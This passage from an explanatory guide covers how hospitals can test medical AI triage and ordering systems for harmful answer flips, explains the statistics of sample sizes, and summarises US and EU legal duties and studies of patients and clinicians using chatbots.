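5. **Have clinicians confirm the answers.** At least two should judge each version separately, without seeing the model's answer or the other version.
6. **Repeat the runs.** Use the settings that the hospital will use, and measure the noise floor for each decision.
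7. **Report harmful flips by group.** Give the number of pairs for each group, and count changes in both directions.
8. **Retest after every change** of model, prompt or retrieval.

The controls need their own pass mark, because a model that correctly ignores jokes but fails to notice blood thinners could still pass on a combined score.

Clinicians will disagree about some of the borderline messages. Dropping these messages removes disputed answers from the answer key but makes the test easier than real work. The hospital can instead keep them in a separate set and report how often the model's answer changes and in which direction, without marking either answer wrong. This set matters most when testing for bias, since a slight preference can decide a close case.

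If the system can also place orders, testers need to compare the orders themselves. In repeated runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in some runs but not others for 26 of its 43 ordering tasks. For 28 tasks, the runs differed in a recorded value, a dose or the test requested. The benchmark also returned a success message to the model for orders it never carried out, some of which the real record server would have rejected. A hospital should therefore test on a copy of its record system that accepts or refuses orders as the live one does.

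Retesting has to cover the whole system, since a model can behave differently with another prompt, on another server or with reasoning switched on. A supplier may update the model without the hospital's involvement, so the contract should require notice of updates. The hospital should keep some test pairs private and replace them from time to time, because a developer could otherwise tune the system to the test.

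### What 300 pairs can show

Suppose the model makes no harmful flips in 300 independent pairs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

At that rate, 10,000 consultations containing similar details would produce about 100 harmful changes. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 100. A few failures raise the bound quickly:

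| Harmful flips in 300 pairs | 95% upper bound | Harmful changes in 10,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 260 |

The bound applies to the 300 pairs as a whole. If only 30 of them involve patients who write in a second language, the bound for that group is 9.5% even if none of those 30 shows a harmful flip. A hospital that wants a bound of 1% for each group needs about 300 pairs from each. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs without a harmful flip, and few hospitals could have clinicians check that many. For decisions where even one harmful flip in a thousand is too many, a clinician would have to review the model's output.

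A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good systems. A model with a true harmful-flip rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of at least one harmful flip in 300 pairs. Adjusting the prompt and trying again after a failure weakens the test. A system with a true rate of 1% passes a single test about 5% of the time, but passes at least once in ten attempts with fresh pairs about 40% of the time. The hospital should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and count all of them.

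The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers make the 300 pairs by changing ten details in each of 30 messages, the real bound could be far higher than 1%.

The testers chose both the cases and the details, so even independent test pairs are not a random sample of consultations. If only one real message in five contains a comparable detail, a 1% flip rate means about 20 harmful changes in 10,000 messages rather than 100. The true figure would be even lower if the testers picked the most damaging sentences they could find. It could be higher if they used mostly clear-cut cases, or if real messages contain several misleading details.

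A trial alongside normal work would give a better estimate. Staff continue to sort the messages, and the model sorts them too, but nobody acts on its answers. Clinicians then take a random sample, mark the details that shouldn't matter, and run each message again without those details. The share of answers that are worse with the details than without them, after allowing for noise, estimates the harm to that hospital's own patients.

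### Legal duties in December 2026

None of the main US or EU rules sets a maximum flip rate. In the United States, the most direct duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule implementing it (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and similar tools. The rule requires reasonable efforts, so a hospital that has documented its tests and corrections is in a better position than one that relied on the supplier's assurances.

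A federal court has since struck down part of the rule. The affected provisions are void insofar as they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, and the government will not enforce them to that extent (Federal Register, 2026). When it announced the notice on 1 June 2026, HHS (2026), the US health department, said the rule's core protections remain in effect. The duty on decision tools therefore still covers the other grounds.

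A hospital should test more details than those on the legal list. The list doesn't include homelessness or income, and the audits found larger effects for homelessness than for race. It covers jokes and typing errors only if they lead to worse care for a protected group.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a health professional if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover models that read X-rays or give medical recommendations directly to patients. The FDA's guidance on decision support explains how the agency interprets these conditions, but it isn't legally binding. The FDA can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a regulated device in advance, including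 how the manufacturer will test them.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is used for emergency patient triage, or if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must meet accuracy and robustness requirements and check their data for bias. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for triage systems and August 2028 for medical devices. The duties for medical devices are not yet in force on either timetable. For triage systems, this depends on whether the delay has become law, so a hospital needs to check the current text of the Act. The EU's existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

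### Testing with the people who will use it

A system can pass written tests and still fail when patients describe their own symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a randomised study run from Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant received medical scenarios written as if they were the patient. The scenarios included lifestyle and medical history details that the decision did not require, so participants had to work out what mattered. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

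| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a chatbot, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The gap between the models alone and the people using them may be somewhat exaggerated, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. That rule favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is sounder because the study assigned chatbots at random.

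The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more symptoms later. A test that adds distractors to complete cases can't detect this problem, because the patient has filtered out a relevant detail before the model receives the case. The models also made filtering errors. In one conversation, the model expanded on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

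Participants also left out many of the models' good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers.

Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these failures well. Scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results for each scenario were only weakly related to real people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions real people named. A hospital that tests its chatbot only on AI patients could therefore approve a system that its real patients can't use well.

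The study is limited because its models date from 2024, its participants were not ill, and its ten scenarios covered common conditions. Newer models may generate better questions, but written cases can't show whether people answer them or follow the advice.

Clinicians' use of a model needs testing too. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina and colleagues recruited 36 medical students. When the students read AI-written summaries of simulated consultations instead of the original cases, they recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often. Testing the models alone would not have shown this change. Experienced doctors might react differently, however.

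For the message-sorting system, the hospital could run a final trial with its nurses. Half would see how the model sorted the original messages, and half would see how it sorted the altered ones. Both groups could also read the messages themselves. The hospital would then compare which patients each group decided to answer that day.
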